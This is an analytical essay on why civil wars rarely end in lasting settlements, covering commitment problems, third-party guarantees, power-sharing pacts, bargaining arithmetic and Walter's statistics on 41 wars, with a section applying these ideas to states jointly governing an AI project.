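# Third-party guarantees and power sharing after civil wars, and their equivalents for a jointly controlled AI

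## Why a side that expects to weaken may refuse a fair settlement

A civil war, fought between a government and organised opponents within its own borders, can end in victory for one side or in a negotiated settlement, in which the enemies agree on terms and stop fighting. The political scientist Barbara Walter reported in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that 55 percent of interstate wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 20 percent of civil wars. Most of the other civil wars continued until the losing side surrendered, fled or died.

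Enemies in civil wars often found terms that both could accept and then went back to fighting, so refusal to talk does not explain why so few of these wars ended in a lasting settlement. Of the 41 civil wars on Walter's list, 17 had formal peace negotiations, and in nearly all of those the negotiators drafted at least a ceasefire. Yet only eight of the 41 wars ended in a settlement that lasted five years. Treaties in Greece, China, Laos and Uganda, among others, collapsed within a year of signing.

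Settlements have become more common since Walter wrote, which reduces the puzzle but does not remove it. In *Crafting Peace* (2007), Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie counted 108 civil wars that stopped, at least for a time, between 1945 and 1999. Victory ended 51 percent of them and a negotiated settlement 35 percent, and in the 1990s negotiation became the main way civil wars ended. The 35 percent is not directly comparable with Walter's 20 percent, because Hartzell and Hoddie did not require the peace to last five years. Of their 38 settlements, 13 later broke down.

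### Why complying with a peace treaty is dangerous

Two states that sign a peace treaty keep their armies. Each may still be tempted to cheat, but on Walter's account peace is tolerable because a state can survive being cheated. It can watch the other's troops, fortify its border, keep a buffer zone, find allies, or cut off trade if the other breaks a term. If the other attacks anyway, a state with its forces intact is roughly where it was before the treaty, and perhaps better off, since it has had time to rest and restock.

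Enemies in a civil war have to share a country afterwards, with one government and normally one army. They must disband or merge their separate forces and hand over the regions and industries they control. Each step leaves a side less able to punish a violation or survive an attack, and its opponent can see that attacking will become easy if it waits long enough. So neither side can rely on the other's promise, even when both sincerely want peace. Some sides refuse to sign, while others sign but become so alert to danger that the smallest violation can make the deal collapse.

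Both sides in Nigeria's civil war of 1967 to 1970 feared what the other would do after a ceasefire. The federal government offered the Ibo, the main people of the breakaway region of Biafra, a general amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs, and mostly Ibo police units in Ibo areas. The Ibo side still refused a ceasefire because it expected a massacre, and the government refused one because it expected the rebels to use the pause to rearm. No outside power offered to protect either side, and the war ended in a federal victory.

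Walter gives three reasons to doubt that the two sides can stay safe by disarming in small, matched steps, or by keeping their weapons until they hold real positions in the new state. First, however slow the schedule, it must eventually pass a point after which a side cannot defend itself, and an opponent need only wait for that point. Second, people living under a plan that is 95 percent safe must still weigh a one-in-twenty chance of annihilation. Third, the new institutions that should take over protection are untested, and their staff were until recently fighting for one side or the other.

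The weakest part of this argument is the premise that the sides must disarm. James Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, asks why rebels could not keep their guns and agree not to use them, though he accepts that many settlements did demand disarmament and ran into serious trouble over it. Hoddie (2014), in *Managing Conflict after Civil War*, points out that the 1995 Dayton Accords, which ended the war in Bosnia, did not require the Serbs to disarm fully or merge their forces with the government's army. Walter herself found that demands to disarm tended to frighten the parties, and that letting each side keep weapons the other could observe made both more willing to carry out the terms. Disarmament therefore seems to be at least partly a choice that treaty drafters make. But even a side that keeps all its weapons can have good reason to reject a settlement.

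### The commitment problem

Political scientists call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem. A bargain fails because one party will later gain from breaking its promise and the other party knows it. It can fail this way even if both sides sign sincerely, because the incentives will change afterwards and no court or police force will enforce the agreement.

The idea helps answer the general question of why wars are fought when some division of power and wealth would normally leave both sides better off than the destruction of lives and property. One common answer is that each side hides its real strength and resolve, and they fight because they misjudge each other. That may well explain how a war starts, but it is much less convincing for a war in its tenth year because, as Fearon observes, fighters on both sides of a long insurgency usually come to know each other's capabilities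 and tactics quite well. Civil wars also tend to be long. *Civil war termination* (Fearon and Laitin, 2008) puts their median length since 1945 at about seven years, against less than three months for wars between states.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that commitment problems also explain wars commonly blamed on a prize the sides cannot divide, such as the presidency or a holy city. Even then, he argues, some agreement exists that both sides would prefer to the costs of war, but they cannot bind themselves to it. In his formal models, bargaining breaks down when shifts in power are large and rapid.

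A side that expects to weaken may refuse even a fair settlement. Suppose a rebel movement is strong enough today to win a third of the seats in a cabinet, but expects to be strong enough to win only a tenth in five years. An offer of a third is fair now, but in five years only the government's promise will protect the seats beyond a tenth, and the government will be able to take them back easily. Offering half the seats would not help much, since the government could take back a half as easily as a third, unless the extra seats made the movement harder to push aside. The movement may therefore reasonably decide to fight now, while it is still strong.

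### Disarming parties and declining parties

That rebel movement has a different problem from one that worries only about handing over its weapons. A *disarming party* is vulnerable for a limited time while it gives up its forces. If it gets through that period, and the new army and government work as planned, this added vulnerability ends. A *declining party* expects to be weaker for good, whether or not it disarms. The same group can be both, but the two conditions have different causes and probably need different remedies.

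Walter's theory is about the danger that a disarming party faces during the transition. She defines an outside guarantee as a promise of protection "during the treaty implementation period", and she advises guarantors to stay until the country has a new government and a new national army.

In Fearon's account, the side that expects to weaken is a rebel group in an outlying region that is strong only because the government is temporarily weak, perhaps from an economic slump, the loss of foreign aid or a struggle for power in the capital. The government would gladly promise the region autonomy in exchange for peace. But both sides expect the government to recover, and the rebels expect it to take the autonomy back when it does. So the war continues, sometimes for many years, although both sides would prefer a deal that held. The government's expected recovery makes its promise unreliable even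 if the rebels keep their weapons.

Fearon thinks the problem is worst where the government has a lasting reason to want control of the region. His main example is what he calls "sons of the soil" wars, in which a local ethnic minority resists migrants from the country's dominant group who settle on its land with the state's support. Everyone can see that political pressure in the capital for more migration will push the government to break any autonomy deal. The rebels in his model are slightly better off than a side in permanent decline, because the government may weaken again and give them another opportunity, but until then they cannot enforce any deal.

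Temporary armed protection may be enough to get a side safely through disarmament, but a side in decline may face its worst danger after the protectors leave. Walter concluded that a durable settlement needs both outside enforcement and political institutions that give each side a secure place.

### Guarantees and power-sharing pacts

The two remedies are third-party guarantees and power-sharing pacts. A *third-party guarantee* is a promise by an outsider, the *guarantor*, to protect the parties or punish violations while they carry out a settlement. The guarantor is usually a state or an international organisation. If it can and will keep its promise, a side that cheats loses more than it gains, so each side can believe the other will comply.

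The parties must also be able to believe the guarantor, and Walter sets three conditions for that. The guarantor needs its own interest in the outcome, such as an alliance, investments or old colonial ties. It must be willing to use force and strong enough to punish whichever side breaks the treaty. It must also show its resolve visibly and at a cost, for instance by stationing troops, as Syria did when it sent 30,000 soldiers to Lebanon in 1976. Walter does not require strict neutrality, and most of the guarantors she studied favoured one side. These conditions are demanding because a guarantee moves the commitment problem to the guarantor, which may also later prefer not to keep its word.

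A *power-sharing pact* is a set of settlement terms that share or divide state power among the former enemies, so that no group controls all of it. *Power Sharing and the Rule of Law* (Hartzell and Hoddie, 2019) defines power-sharing institutions as rules that settle how groups will make decisions and that allocate decision-making rights and access to state resources among the rivals. In their earlier work, beginning with *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), Hartzell and Hoddie distinguish four kinds of power sharing.

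- *Political* power sharing gives each group a place in central government, through proportional elections, reserved offices or cabinet seats. Lebanon's 1958 settlement created a cabinet of two government and two opposition leaders.
- *Military* power sharing gives former enemies a part in the security forces. In a 2014 agreement with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel movement on the island of Mindanao, the Philippine government undertook to bring the movement's fighters into the national army.
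- *Territorial* power sharing gives a group some self-rule where it lives, through federalism or regional autonomy. The same Philippine agreement provided for an autonomous region on Mindanao with its own parliament.
- *Economic* power sharing distributes wealth or control over resources. Under the Philippine agreement the central government also had to share revenue from Mindanao's natural resources with the new region.

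A pact of this sort can give a declining party protection that lasts after foreign troops leave, such as a regional government with its own income or a block of officers in the national army. If those positions let each side make the other worse off for breaking the settlement, it becomes *self-enforcing*, meaning that both sides have reason to keep it without anyone outside having to step in.

One objection to power sharing is that it also depends on promises, and Fearon and Laitin distinguish three that the enemies may be unable to make credibly. Neither side can promise not to seize the whole government once it has a share of it. A side that seizes the government cannot promise to spare the loser. A loser who is spared cannot promise not to take up arms again, which gives the winner a reason to destroy it. Both sides may therefore prefer to keep fighting. Fearon and Laitin also found that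 real power sharing was a rare outcome of wars over the central government and somewhat more common, in the form of regional autonomy, in separatist wars. Hoddie, by contrast, writes that the vast majority of recent peace agreements include power-sharing terms. These findings are compatible because Hoddie is describing what the parties signed, while Fearon and Laitin mostly judged outcomes by whether the rebels ended up with the power they had fought for.

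### A jointly controlled AI

Similar distrust could arise among states or groups that agree to build and run a powerful AI together. A *jointly controlled AI* has several *principals*, the people, groups or states it is meant to act for, who decide its objectives and use under an agreement. Among other things, they must agree on the *alignment target*, which is the set of values, instructions or rules that developers train the AI to follow. Suppose they reach a fair compromise, but one principal expects the finished AI to make the others much stronger. That principal then has to ask what will keep the compromise in place afterwards.

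*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a concrete version of this arrangement. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan borrows from Intelsat, the international body that set up a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, member states' votes in Intelsat depended on how much they used the system. Nine countries would found the AGI project, with the United States holding 52 percent of the votes and the other eight sharing 15 percent. The plan is only a proposal, which its author describes as work in progress, so it is much weaker evidence than the record of actual wars.

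A partner in such a project could be marginalised in at least three ways. First, it could be *outvoted*. Most decisions in the plan need only a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Changing the alignment target would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. This protects against the largest partner acting alone, but three of the nine founders could oppose a change and still lose if the others had enough votes.

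A partner that expects to weaken could be cut off from access to the AI. Whoever holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model given enough computing power. Another partner that seized the weights and the data centres could therefore ignore the voting rules. Forethought considers this case, in which the United States takes full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

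A partner could also weaken because it is *no longer needed*. The smaller partners in the plan have influence because they can withhold chips, chip-making machines, skilled people and access to their markets. An AI that does nearly all useful work more cheaply than people would make foreign engineers easier to do without. In time it might also help the leading country build the chip-making equipment it now buys from the Netherlands. This possibility is an inference from the plan's definition of AGI, and nobody knows how fast it would happen. A partner in this position could keep its vote and its access, and even grow richer, but still lose the means of making anyone honour the agreement.

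A founding member would agree to stop training frontier models, the most capable AI systems, outside the project, much as a party to a civil war settlement gives up its separate army. It might also weaken, like a declining side in a civil war, as the other members came to need it less. The draft treaty is only an interim arrangement, and members would have until five years after the arrival of AGI, or until 2045 if that came sooner, to agree on definitive terms. A partner whose influence rests on chips or skilled labour might therefore be negotiating those terms after the AI had made both less valuable.

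## What bargaining theory says each device must do

A side that expects to weaken needs a reason to believe that its opponent will still keep the bargain later. Political scientists use simple bargaining models to work out how strong that reason must be. One example, with invented round numbers, can illustrate most of what they have found.

### A fair split that nobody believes

Suppose a government and a rebel movement are fighting over the benefits of controlling the state, worth 100 in total. In a war to the finish, each side loses 10 whoever wins, and the rebels win with probability 0.4. War is then worth 30 to the rebels (0.4 × 100, less 10) and 50 to the government (0.6 × 100, less 10). Together they expect only 80, because fighting destroys 20. Both sides would therefore do better than war under any division that gives the rebels more than 30 and the government more than 50. For example,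 giving the rebels 40 and the government 60 leaves each side 10 better off.

Now suppose the settlement requires the rebels to disband their forces, which cuts their chance of winning a new war to 0.1. The government would then get 60 by honouring the split but 80 by attacking, and an attack would leave the rebels with nothing. The rebels can foresee this, so signing is worth 0 to them and fighting on is worth 30.

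The gain from attacking depends on the balance of power that the settlement leaves behind:

| Rebels' chance of winning after the settlement | Government's payoff from attacking | Rebels' payoff from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 60 |

Changing the split would not make the deal hold. Once the rebels disarm, the government can get 80 by attacking, so it will leave them at most 20, which is less than the 30 they can get by fighting now. If disarmament cut the rebels' chance of winning only to 0.25, the government could get 65 by attacking, and a split of 33 for the rebels and 67 for the government would hold.

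Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the government's payoff from war rises from 50 to 80, a shift of 30, which is larger than the surplus of 20.

Powell's rule also allows for payment in advance. Suppose the prize is an income of 10 a year, and both sides value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 100 today. The government could hand over the entire first year's income of 10 before the rebels disarm. After that it can credibly promise them only 20, which is worth 18 today. The total is 28, still slightly less than the 30 they expect from war.

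### Disarming step by step

Walter thinks that making a large shift in power gradual only postpones the danger, and the table shows why. In its example, the rebels disarm in three steps, and their chance of winning falls from 0.4 to 0.3, then to 0.2 and 0.1. The government gains nothing by attacking after the first step. It could gain 10 by attacking after the second, but 20 by waiting until after the third. Rebels who foresee this will stop after the first step, and the government may well take that as proof of bad faith.

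Powell's arithmetic supports slow disarmament more than Walter does. If disarmament takes two years, and the rebels' chance of winning falls to 0.25 and then to 0.1, the government can give them the state's whole income for two years before they reach their weakest point. That package is worth about 35 to the rebels, which is more than they would expect from war. So in principle a gradual plan can work if the side giving up its arms gets most of its reward early. In practice, few governments could sign away the state's whole income, even for two years, and rebels who are still armed can use the money to buy weapons.

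Walter (1999), in *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, adds the practical objection that weapons are easy to buy and hide. A side can hand in rifles, send soldiers home and still keep its best regiments ready. Disarming both armies at the same pace does not remove this danger, because a hidden force matters more as the visible ones shrink. Suppose the government has 60,000 troops and the rebels 40,000, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the troops, and the government secretly keeps 6,000 of the troops it claims to send home. When half of each army has supposedly gone home, the rebels' chance has fallen only from 0.40 to 0.36. When nine-tenths have supposedly gone, the government has 12,000 troops against 4,000, and the rebels' chance is 0.25. At the end, the government has 6,000 troops and the rebels have none, so the rebels' chance is zero.

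Walter describes the result as a security dilemma in reverse. In an ordinary security dilemma, one side arms to protect itself, which frightens the other into arming too. Here, each side feels less safe as it disarms, grows more alert to violations, and becomes less willing to continue. A side may understandably hide a few weapons as insurance, but the other side cannot tell whether they are meant for an attack. Inspectors can give some warning, but Walter doubts that groups facing possible slaughter will rely on early detection for their safety.

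Her point about slaughter is harder to support with arithmetic alone. Rebels who have a 95 percent chance of receiving their 40 expect 38, which is more than the 30 they get from war. To prefer war, they would have to count a massacre as a loss of more than 160. They would also have to believe that a massacre would follow betrayal but not defeat on the battlefield, when often it could follow either.

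Fearon and Laitin offer a better reason for refusing to share power. In their model, both war and power sharing can end with one side eliminating the other, but a deadlocked war delays that, so a side that keeps fighting will probably survive another year. The two sides therefore try to share power only if the harm from fighting is large compared with the harm of elimination multiplied by the chance that the deadlock continues. This fits long guerrilla wars, which each side can sustain with little loss and which are slow to produce a winner. But Fearon and Laitin also assume that any pact collapses at once, so their model can't be used to predict whether people would turn down a pact that was 95 percent safe. Researchers have since studied how people behave when they face commitment problems in the laboratory.

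### Can a government prove that it is sincere?

Some governments would keep their word even when they could gain by breaking it. If the rebels could recognise such a government, they could disarm safely. A costly signal is an action meant to help them recognise one, because a side with hostile plans would lose too much by copying it.

In the example, such a signal is hard to find. A sincere government gets 60 from the settlement and 50 from war, so it will give up as much as 10 to prove itself. A treacherous government that fools the rebels gets 80 instead of 50, so it will give up as much as 30 to look sincere. It can therefore match any signal the sincere government would be willing to send. Walter reaches the same conclusion without numbers. Gestures strong enough to convince, such as disarming first, are so dangerous that even peaceful groups avoid them, and safer ones are easy to fake.

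A signal can still work if sending it harms a treacherous government more than a sincere one. Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, argue that carrying out the military terms of a settlement signals real commitment, because leaders who do so give up part of what they fought for and risk a revolt among their own followers. In the 16 agreements they studied, peace was more likely to last where the parties carried out these terms completely. *From Words to Deeds* (2008) extends the reasoning to other kinds of pact. Leaders sacrifice more by carrying out military and territorial terms than political ones, so an opponent should learn less from seeing the political terms honoured.

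The two burdens that Hoddie and Hartzell name may not be enough to separate honest leaders from dishonest ones, since a leader who plans a later attack could put up with both for a while. Military terms add a burden that falls mainly on dishonest leaders, because a government that takes rebel officers and units into its army makes any later attack of its own less likely to succeed. A military pact can also keep the peace by changing who would win a new war, even if it signals nothing about leaders' intentions. A peace that lasts after full implementation could therefore be due to the signal or to the change in military strength.

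### What a guarantor has to add

Suppose an outsider promises to punish an attack on the disarmed rebels. Let *q* be the probability that it acts and *F* the penalty it then imposes on the government. Attacking is now worth 80 − *qF* and complying is still worth 60, so the government complies if *qF* is at least 20. A guarantor that is certain to act needs to impose a penalty of only 20. One that acts half the time needs a penalty of 40, and one that acts one time in ten needs a penalty of 200, twice the value of the prize.

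Walter's three conditions for a credible guarantor fit this formula quite closely.

- *Self-interest* raises *q*, because a guarantor with something of its own at stake is more likely to act.
- *Enough force* raises *F*. Walter wants the guarantor to be at least as strong as the side it may have to punish, and gives Ethiopia's size relative to Sudan as an example.
- *Signalled resolve* makes the other two believable. Instead of a large army, a guarantor can station a small force as a trip wire, so that an attack on it would draw in the rest of its troops. It can also put soldiers at borders, munitions stores and the camps where fighters assemble, and get its own government's approval in advance for further action.

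A guarantor achieves little if either *F* or *q* is small. A great power with no stake in the country has a large *F* but a small *q*, and a concerned but weak neighbour has the reverse.

The rebels have to judge all this before they disarm. If the guarantee is real they get 40, and if it is a sham the government attacks and they get 0. Since war is worth 30, they should sign only if they think the guarantee is at least 75% likely to be real. That is a high threshold for a promise from foreigners, and it helps to explain why, according to Walter, the UNITA rebels in Angola refused to begin demobilising until a UN force of 12,000 was in place.

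Letting the rebels keep some weapons makes the guarantor's job easier. If they keep enough to have a 0.2 chance of winning, an attack is worth 70 to the government, and *qF* needs to be only 10. The rebels would now get 10 from a sham guarantee, so they can sign if they think there is at least about a 0.67 chance that the guarantee is real. Peacekeepers can have a similar effect by protecting people directly. If troops around the assembly camps raise the rebels' chance of surviving and winning from 0.1 to 0.3, the government gains nothing by attacking, even if nobody would punish it afterwards.

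An outside guarantee cannot create a bargain where none exists. Walter says it works only when the enemies are already looking for an alternative to war. Her *Committing to Peace* (2002) divides the ending of a war into three steps: deciding to negotiate, agreeing on terms and carrying them out. Her theory is mainly about the third. In the example, the guarantor leaves the values of war at 30 and 50 and makes a split between them believable.

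### When the guarantor goes home

A disarming party needs the guarantor only temporarily. If a new national army that includes rebel soldiers restores the movement's chance of winning to 0.3 after two years, the guarantor can leave then. A declining party is in a worse position. If its chance stays at 0.1 permanently, the government will take everything back on the day the guarantor leaves.

The rebels' 40 is then an income of 4 a year that stops when the guarantor leaves. With the same discount factor of 0.9, an income that lasts for *T* years is worth 40 × (1 − 0.9^*T*). The rebels do better by signing than by fighting only if this value reaches 30. It is 29.8 after 13 years and 30.8 after 14, so the guarantor must stay for at least 14 years.

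That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rebels received half the income instead of 40 percent, nine years would be enough. If they cared more about the future, with a discount factor of 0.95, they would need 28 years, because more of what they value would come after the guarantor had left. A movement that cares about later generations is therefore harder to reassure with a temporary force than one whose leaders care mainly about the next decade.

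A government that expects the guarantor to leave also has good reason to behave well until then. Its good conduct under supervision is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards, and the guarantor may leave believing that the danger has passed. Walter relies on power sharing for the years after the guarantor's departure.

### What makes a pact self-enforcing

Suppose there is no guarantor, but a power-sharing pact leaves the rebels with some lasting chance *p* of winning a new war. Under the 40/60 split, the government gains nothing by attacking if 100 × (1 − *p*) − 10 is no more than 60, so *p* must be at least 0.3. The rebels gain nothing by attacking if 100*p* − 10 is no more than 40, so *p* must be at most 0.5. Between 0.3 and 0.5, neither side gains by attacking, so the settlement is self-enforcing.

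The window is centered on the rebels' share of the prize, so a movement with 40 percent of the income and a 40 percent chance of winning a war is in the middle of it. If its chance falls to 10 percent while its share stays at 40 percent, the government will take the difference, even if the constitution guarantees the rebels' share. The window is wider when war is more costly. If war cost each side 2 instead of 10, the window would shrink to between 38 and 42 percent, and a modest change in either side's strength could end the peace.

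So a pact has to do more than allocate seats. Walter argues that elections and new constitutions give former enemies little protection just after a war, because the winner of the first vote can ignore or rewrite the rules, and the loser may never get a second chance. She expects each side to ask for a fixed share of office whatever the election result, continued control of some territory, and some military power. She says the parties can keep military power after their armies formally disband by filling the new army with equal numbers from each side, sending soldiers home with their weapons, letting regions police themselves, or putting one side's officers in charge of the other side's troops. Each of these methods affects *p* as well as the division of the prize.

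Terrain and popular support can have the same effect without any pact. In Fearon and Laitin's model, stable power sharing is possible if eliminating the loser of a struggle for power would take more effort than it is worth to the winner, for instance because the rebels could easily return to guerrilla war in their home region.

Mozambique is Walter's main example. The FRELIMO government and the RENAMO rebels signed a peace agreement in October 1992, after 17 years of war. FRELIMO had agreed to multiparty elections, RENAMO's main political demand, almost two years earlier, and most of the talks after that were about guarantees. RENAMO got a large UN presence, half the places in a new army of 30,000, and the right to stay until the elections in the areas it held. FRELIMO won the presidency in 1994 and refused to form a coalition. RENAMO in turn refused to give up authority in the five provinces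 it had won, but it did not go back to war.

Walter thinks RENAMO could accept its exclusion from the cabinet because it still had soldiers, territory and a fair chance at the next election. Other observers credit a military stalemate, the loss of foreign aid, drought and skilful mediators. She replies that these pressures had all been present for years without producing a settlement. That is reasonable, though drought and stalemate may have taken a long time to wear both sides down. Mozambique also had about 6,000 UN peacekeepers, so we can't tell from this case whether the pact would have been enough without them. Walter was writing in 1999, only a few years into the peace.

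### When sharing power makes the other side too strong

Most accounts of power sharing focus on protecting the weaker side, so the upper edge of the window is easy to forget. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argues that a share of power can also be used to take the rest. A cabinet post, an army command or a regional government gives its holder troops, information and followers as well as income. Paine calls this the threat-enhancing effect.

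Paine's clearest example from a civil war is Chad. A 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties and called for them to merge their forces. Before they did, the defence minister attacked the government with his own troops, and he had won by 1982. Paine also cites evidence from Africa that ethnic groups with posts in central government attempt coups more often, and succeed more often, than groups without them.

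In the example, suppose the pact gives the rebels so much of the army that their chance of winning rises to 0.7. They could then get 60 by attacking, so the government would have to raise their share from 40 to 60 to keep the peace. That would leave the government with 40, but it can get 50 by fighting now, so it will refuse to share power even though a milder pact would have suited both sides. The highest chance it can accept is 0.6, where the rebels would demand 50 and leave it the same 50 it could get by fighting. Paine's general condition has the same form, in that a ruler will share power only if the ruler loses no more from the opposition's gain in fighting strength than a revolt would destroy.

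Here the rebels, rather than the government, have the commitment problem. The government could safely sign if the rebels could promise never to use their new strength to ask for more, but nothing holds them to such a promise. Paine finds that conflict can also start because the ruler delays sharing power. An opposition that hopes for a power-sharing deal later may accept temporary payments in the meantime, which tempts the ruler to keep delaying in the hope that no revolt comes, and sometimes the opposition does revolt.

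Paine's model covers authoritarian rulers in general, and its basic version assumes that a ruler cannot take back power once he has shared it. That is an optimistic assumption for a country just out of a civil war. When Paine drops it, the same shift in power can help keep the peace, because an opposition with its own troops or region can stop the ruler from taking back what the pact granted. Whether a pact makes a country more peaceful or more dangerous then depends partly on whether the power it transfers is more useful for defence or for attack.

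Powell's work on first-strike advantages shows how much this can matter. Suppose attacking first adds 0.1 to a side's chance of winning. The government then gains by attacking if *p* is below 0.4, and the rebels gain by attacking if *p* is above 0.4, so the window shrinks to a single point. Any larger advantage eliminates it. If attacking first instead subtracts 0.1, the window widens to between 0.2 and 0.6. This suggests that giving former rebels police who can hold their own province is safer than giving them a garrison in the capital, though neither Powell nor Paine puts it this way.

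The example has so far assumed that the pact fixes *p* permanently, but governments can change it afterwards by buying weapons, replacing commanders and building roads into rebel areas, and each step may be too small to fight over. Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, studies a ruler who gets repeated chances to grab more power, up to some physical limit, with no outside enforcer. Peace can hold if the opposition is ready to fight as soon as the ruler passes an agreed line short of that limit, and the ruler knows it. Luo finds that this works only when the limit is neither very high nor very low. The ruler has too much to gain from going on if the limit is very high, and the opposition probably has too little to fear from a grab for its threat to be believable if the limit is very low.

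Even then, whether war breaks out depends on what each side expects. Suppose the government has pushed the rebels' chance down to 0.3, the lower edge of the window. Fighting now would bring them 20. If they expect the government to continue until their chance is 0.1, they should fight, because waiting will leave them with nothing. If they expect it to stop, they should stay quiet and keep their 40. But a government that thinks the rebels are about to fight has good reason to seize what it can first, which is what the rebels feared. In Luo's model, such suspicion can start a war even when a workable agreement exists. Communication makes these misunderstandings less likely, but Luo finds that it also makes it much harder for the government to commit to restraint, presumably because a government that expects to talk things over after a power grab has less to fear from making one.

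## Statistical studies of outside guarantees

In theory, a credible guarantor can make a fair settlement hold when the two sides cannot do so alone. To find out how often this has happened, Walter compared 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990, including those without negotiations. Every guaranteed settlement on her list held. Her results look almost too good, but they are still the best-known statistical case for third-party guarantees.

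### Walter's 41 wars

Walter took her definition of a civil war from the Correlates of War project, which keeps a widely used list of armed conflicts. To qualify, a war had to kill at least 1,000 people a year in battle, take place inside recognised borders and involve the national government, and both sides had to be able to fight back. Some of these wars were small, but leaving out the borderline ones made no significant difference to her results.

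Seventeen of the 41 wars had serious negotiations. Walter counted talks as serious only if the sides met face to face, discussed the real issues, seemed to act in good faith, and were both strong enough to win important concessions. She excluded talks about how a beaten side would surrender. She counted a settlement as a success if all the fighting parties had bargained over it, the opposition survived as an organisation, and the war stopped for at least five years. She chose five years to see whether a settlement would survive the first general election. If a treaty broke down sooner, she classified the war by its eventual military result.

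She then graded any outside promise to protect the parties while they carried out the treaty.

- A *weak* guarantee was a public promise to intervene if the treaty broke down. The leader of the outside state, or a direct envoy, had to make it during the talks, but no troops had to be sent.
- A *moderate* guarantee put at least 500 soldiers in the country before the parties began to carry out the treaty.
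- A *strong* guarantee put at least 10,000 there.

| Outside guarantee | Wars | Ended in victory for one side | Ended in a settlement that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 33 | 2 |
| Weak | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Strong | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The six guaranteed settlements were those in Lebanon in 1958 and 1976, the Dominican Republic in 1965, Sudan in 1972, Zimbabwe in 1979 and Nicaragua in 1989.

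The first row of the table overstates the harm of lacking a guarantor, because in 24 of its 35 wars the sides never negotiated seriously and there was no settlement to guarantee. Of the 17 wars with serious negotiations, six produced guaranteed settlements, all of which held, and two of the other 11 also ended in a lasting settlement.

Walter summarised the relationship with a correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they always go together. It was 0.841 for all 41 wars and 0.783 for the 17 with negotiations. Both figures are based only on whether a guarantee existed, so they don't show whether strong guarantees work better than weak ones. Luck is an unlikely explanation even with only 17 cases. If guarantees made no difference, the chance that all six negotiations with guarantees would be among the eight successes is about 1 in 440.

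Other explanations did much less well. Longer and deadlier wars were somewhat more likely to end in a settlement, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.37 across all 41 wars, but both correlations fell to about 0.02 among the 17 wars with negotiations. Walter concludes that long, deadly wars push enemies to negotiate but do not determine whether the talks succeed. A military stalemate still mattered once talks had begun (0.49), which she attributes to each side being safer when its opponent cannot easily overrun it. Ethnic wars ended in settlements about as often as other wars. So did wars over territory, though one might expect them to be easier to settle than wars over the central government. Only half of the successful settlements had a mediator.

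She could not properly test all these factors together. The usual method, logistic regression, estimates how much each factor changes the odds of success while holding the others constant. Because no guaranteed settlement had failed, it could not produce a sensible estimate for guarantees, and she left the details out of the article.

### Colombia and Yemen

Two settlements, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, lasted without a guarantor. Walter argues that these exceptions support her theory because neither war was fought between organised armies loyal to the two sides.

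In Colombia, small bands of armed peasants did most of the fighting for the Conservative and Liberal parties, while the national army mostly stayed out. In Yemen, the Royalist rebels had no regular army and had to bargain with tribal sheikhs for fighters before each large operation. Once the rivals in each country had agreed on terms, they could buy the loyalty of the Colombian generals or the Yemeni tribes. Neither side had to disarm, because the settlement did not require them to disband two hostile armies and merge what remained.

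This is a reasonable account of both wars, though Walter offers it for cases that her main prediction missed. In Colombia, the two parties divided political posts equally and took turns in the presidency, so each knew in advance how much power it would have. Walter mentions this arrangement in a footnote as an extra source of security, but it could equally well be the main reason the peace lasted, in which case Colombia is evidence for power sharing. The Yemeni settlement was also unusual in that its detailed political and military terms were never written down.

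### Weaker guarantees went with stronger pacts

Since every guarantee worked, Walter could not compare the success of weak and strong ones. She compared the treaties instead and found that outside protection was weakest where the treaty itself gave each side the most protection.

The weakest guarantee, an Ethiopian promise to the southern Sudanese rebels in 1972, accompanied some of the most detailed provisions for self-rule and a shared army. At the other extreme, in Lebanon, about 14,000 American troops backed the four-man coalition cabinet of 1958, and an even larger Arab force, most of it Syrian, backed a 1976 agreement that did not address the country's political and religious disputes.

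Nicaragua was an intermediate case. The 1989 agreement between the left-wing Sandinista government and the Contra rebels provided for free elections and 23 development zones that the Contras could govern and police. The zones covered a fifth of the country. Contras who chose to disarm could gather in five areas under UN control, and government forces had to stay at least 20 kilometres away. After the Sandinistas lost the election, they kept command of the army, which gave them protection too. The outside force was only 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers.

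A trade-off like this one would follow from the bargaining arithmetic, but six settlements are too few to show that one kind of protection replaced the other. The weaker guarantees also tended to follow the more destructive wars, and exhausted enemies may have been both more willing to write a detailed pact and less tempted to break it. Walter thinks even the most detailed pact needs some outside guarantee. Her example is Nigeria, where generous terms without a guarantor did not end the war.

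### Bargains that were signed and then abandoned

Walter's 2002 book extends the analysis to all civil wars that began between 1940 and 1992. About half of them had formal peace negotiations. Of these negotiations, 62 percent produced a signed bargain with both political and military terms, but the parties failed to carry out almost half of those bargains. Only about a third of the negotiations therefore ended in a working peace.

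Different conditions mattered before and after the signing. Costly wars brought the sides to the table, and stalemates, mediators and territorial aims helped them reach a bargain. The bargains that the sides signed and carried out differed from the others in having an outside guarantee and a guaranteed share of political, military or territorial power.

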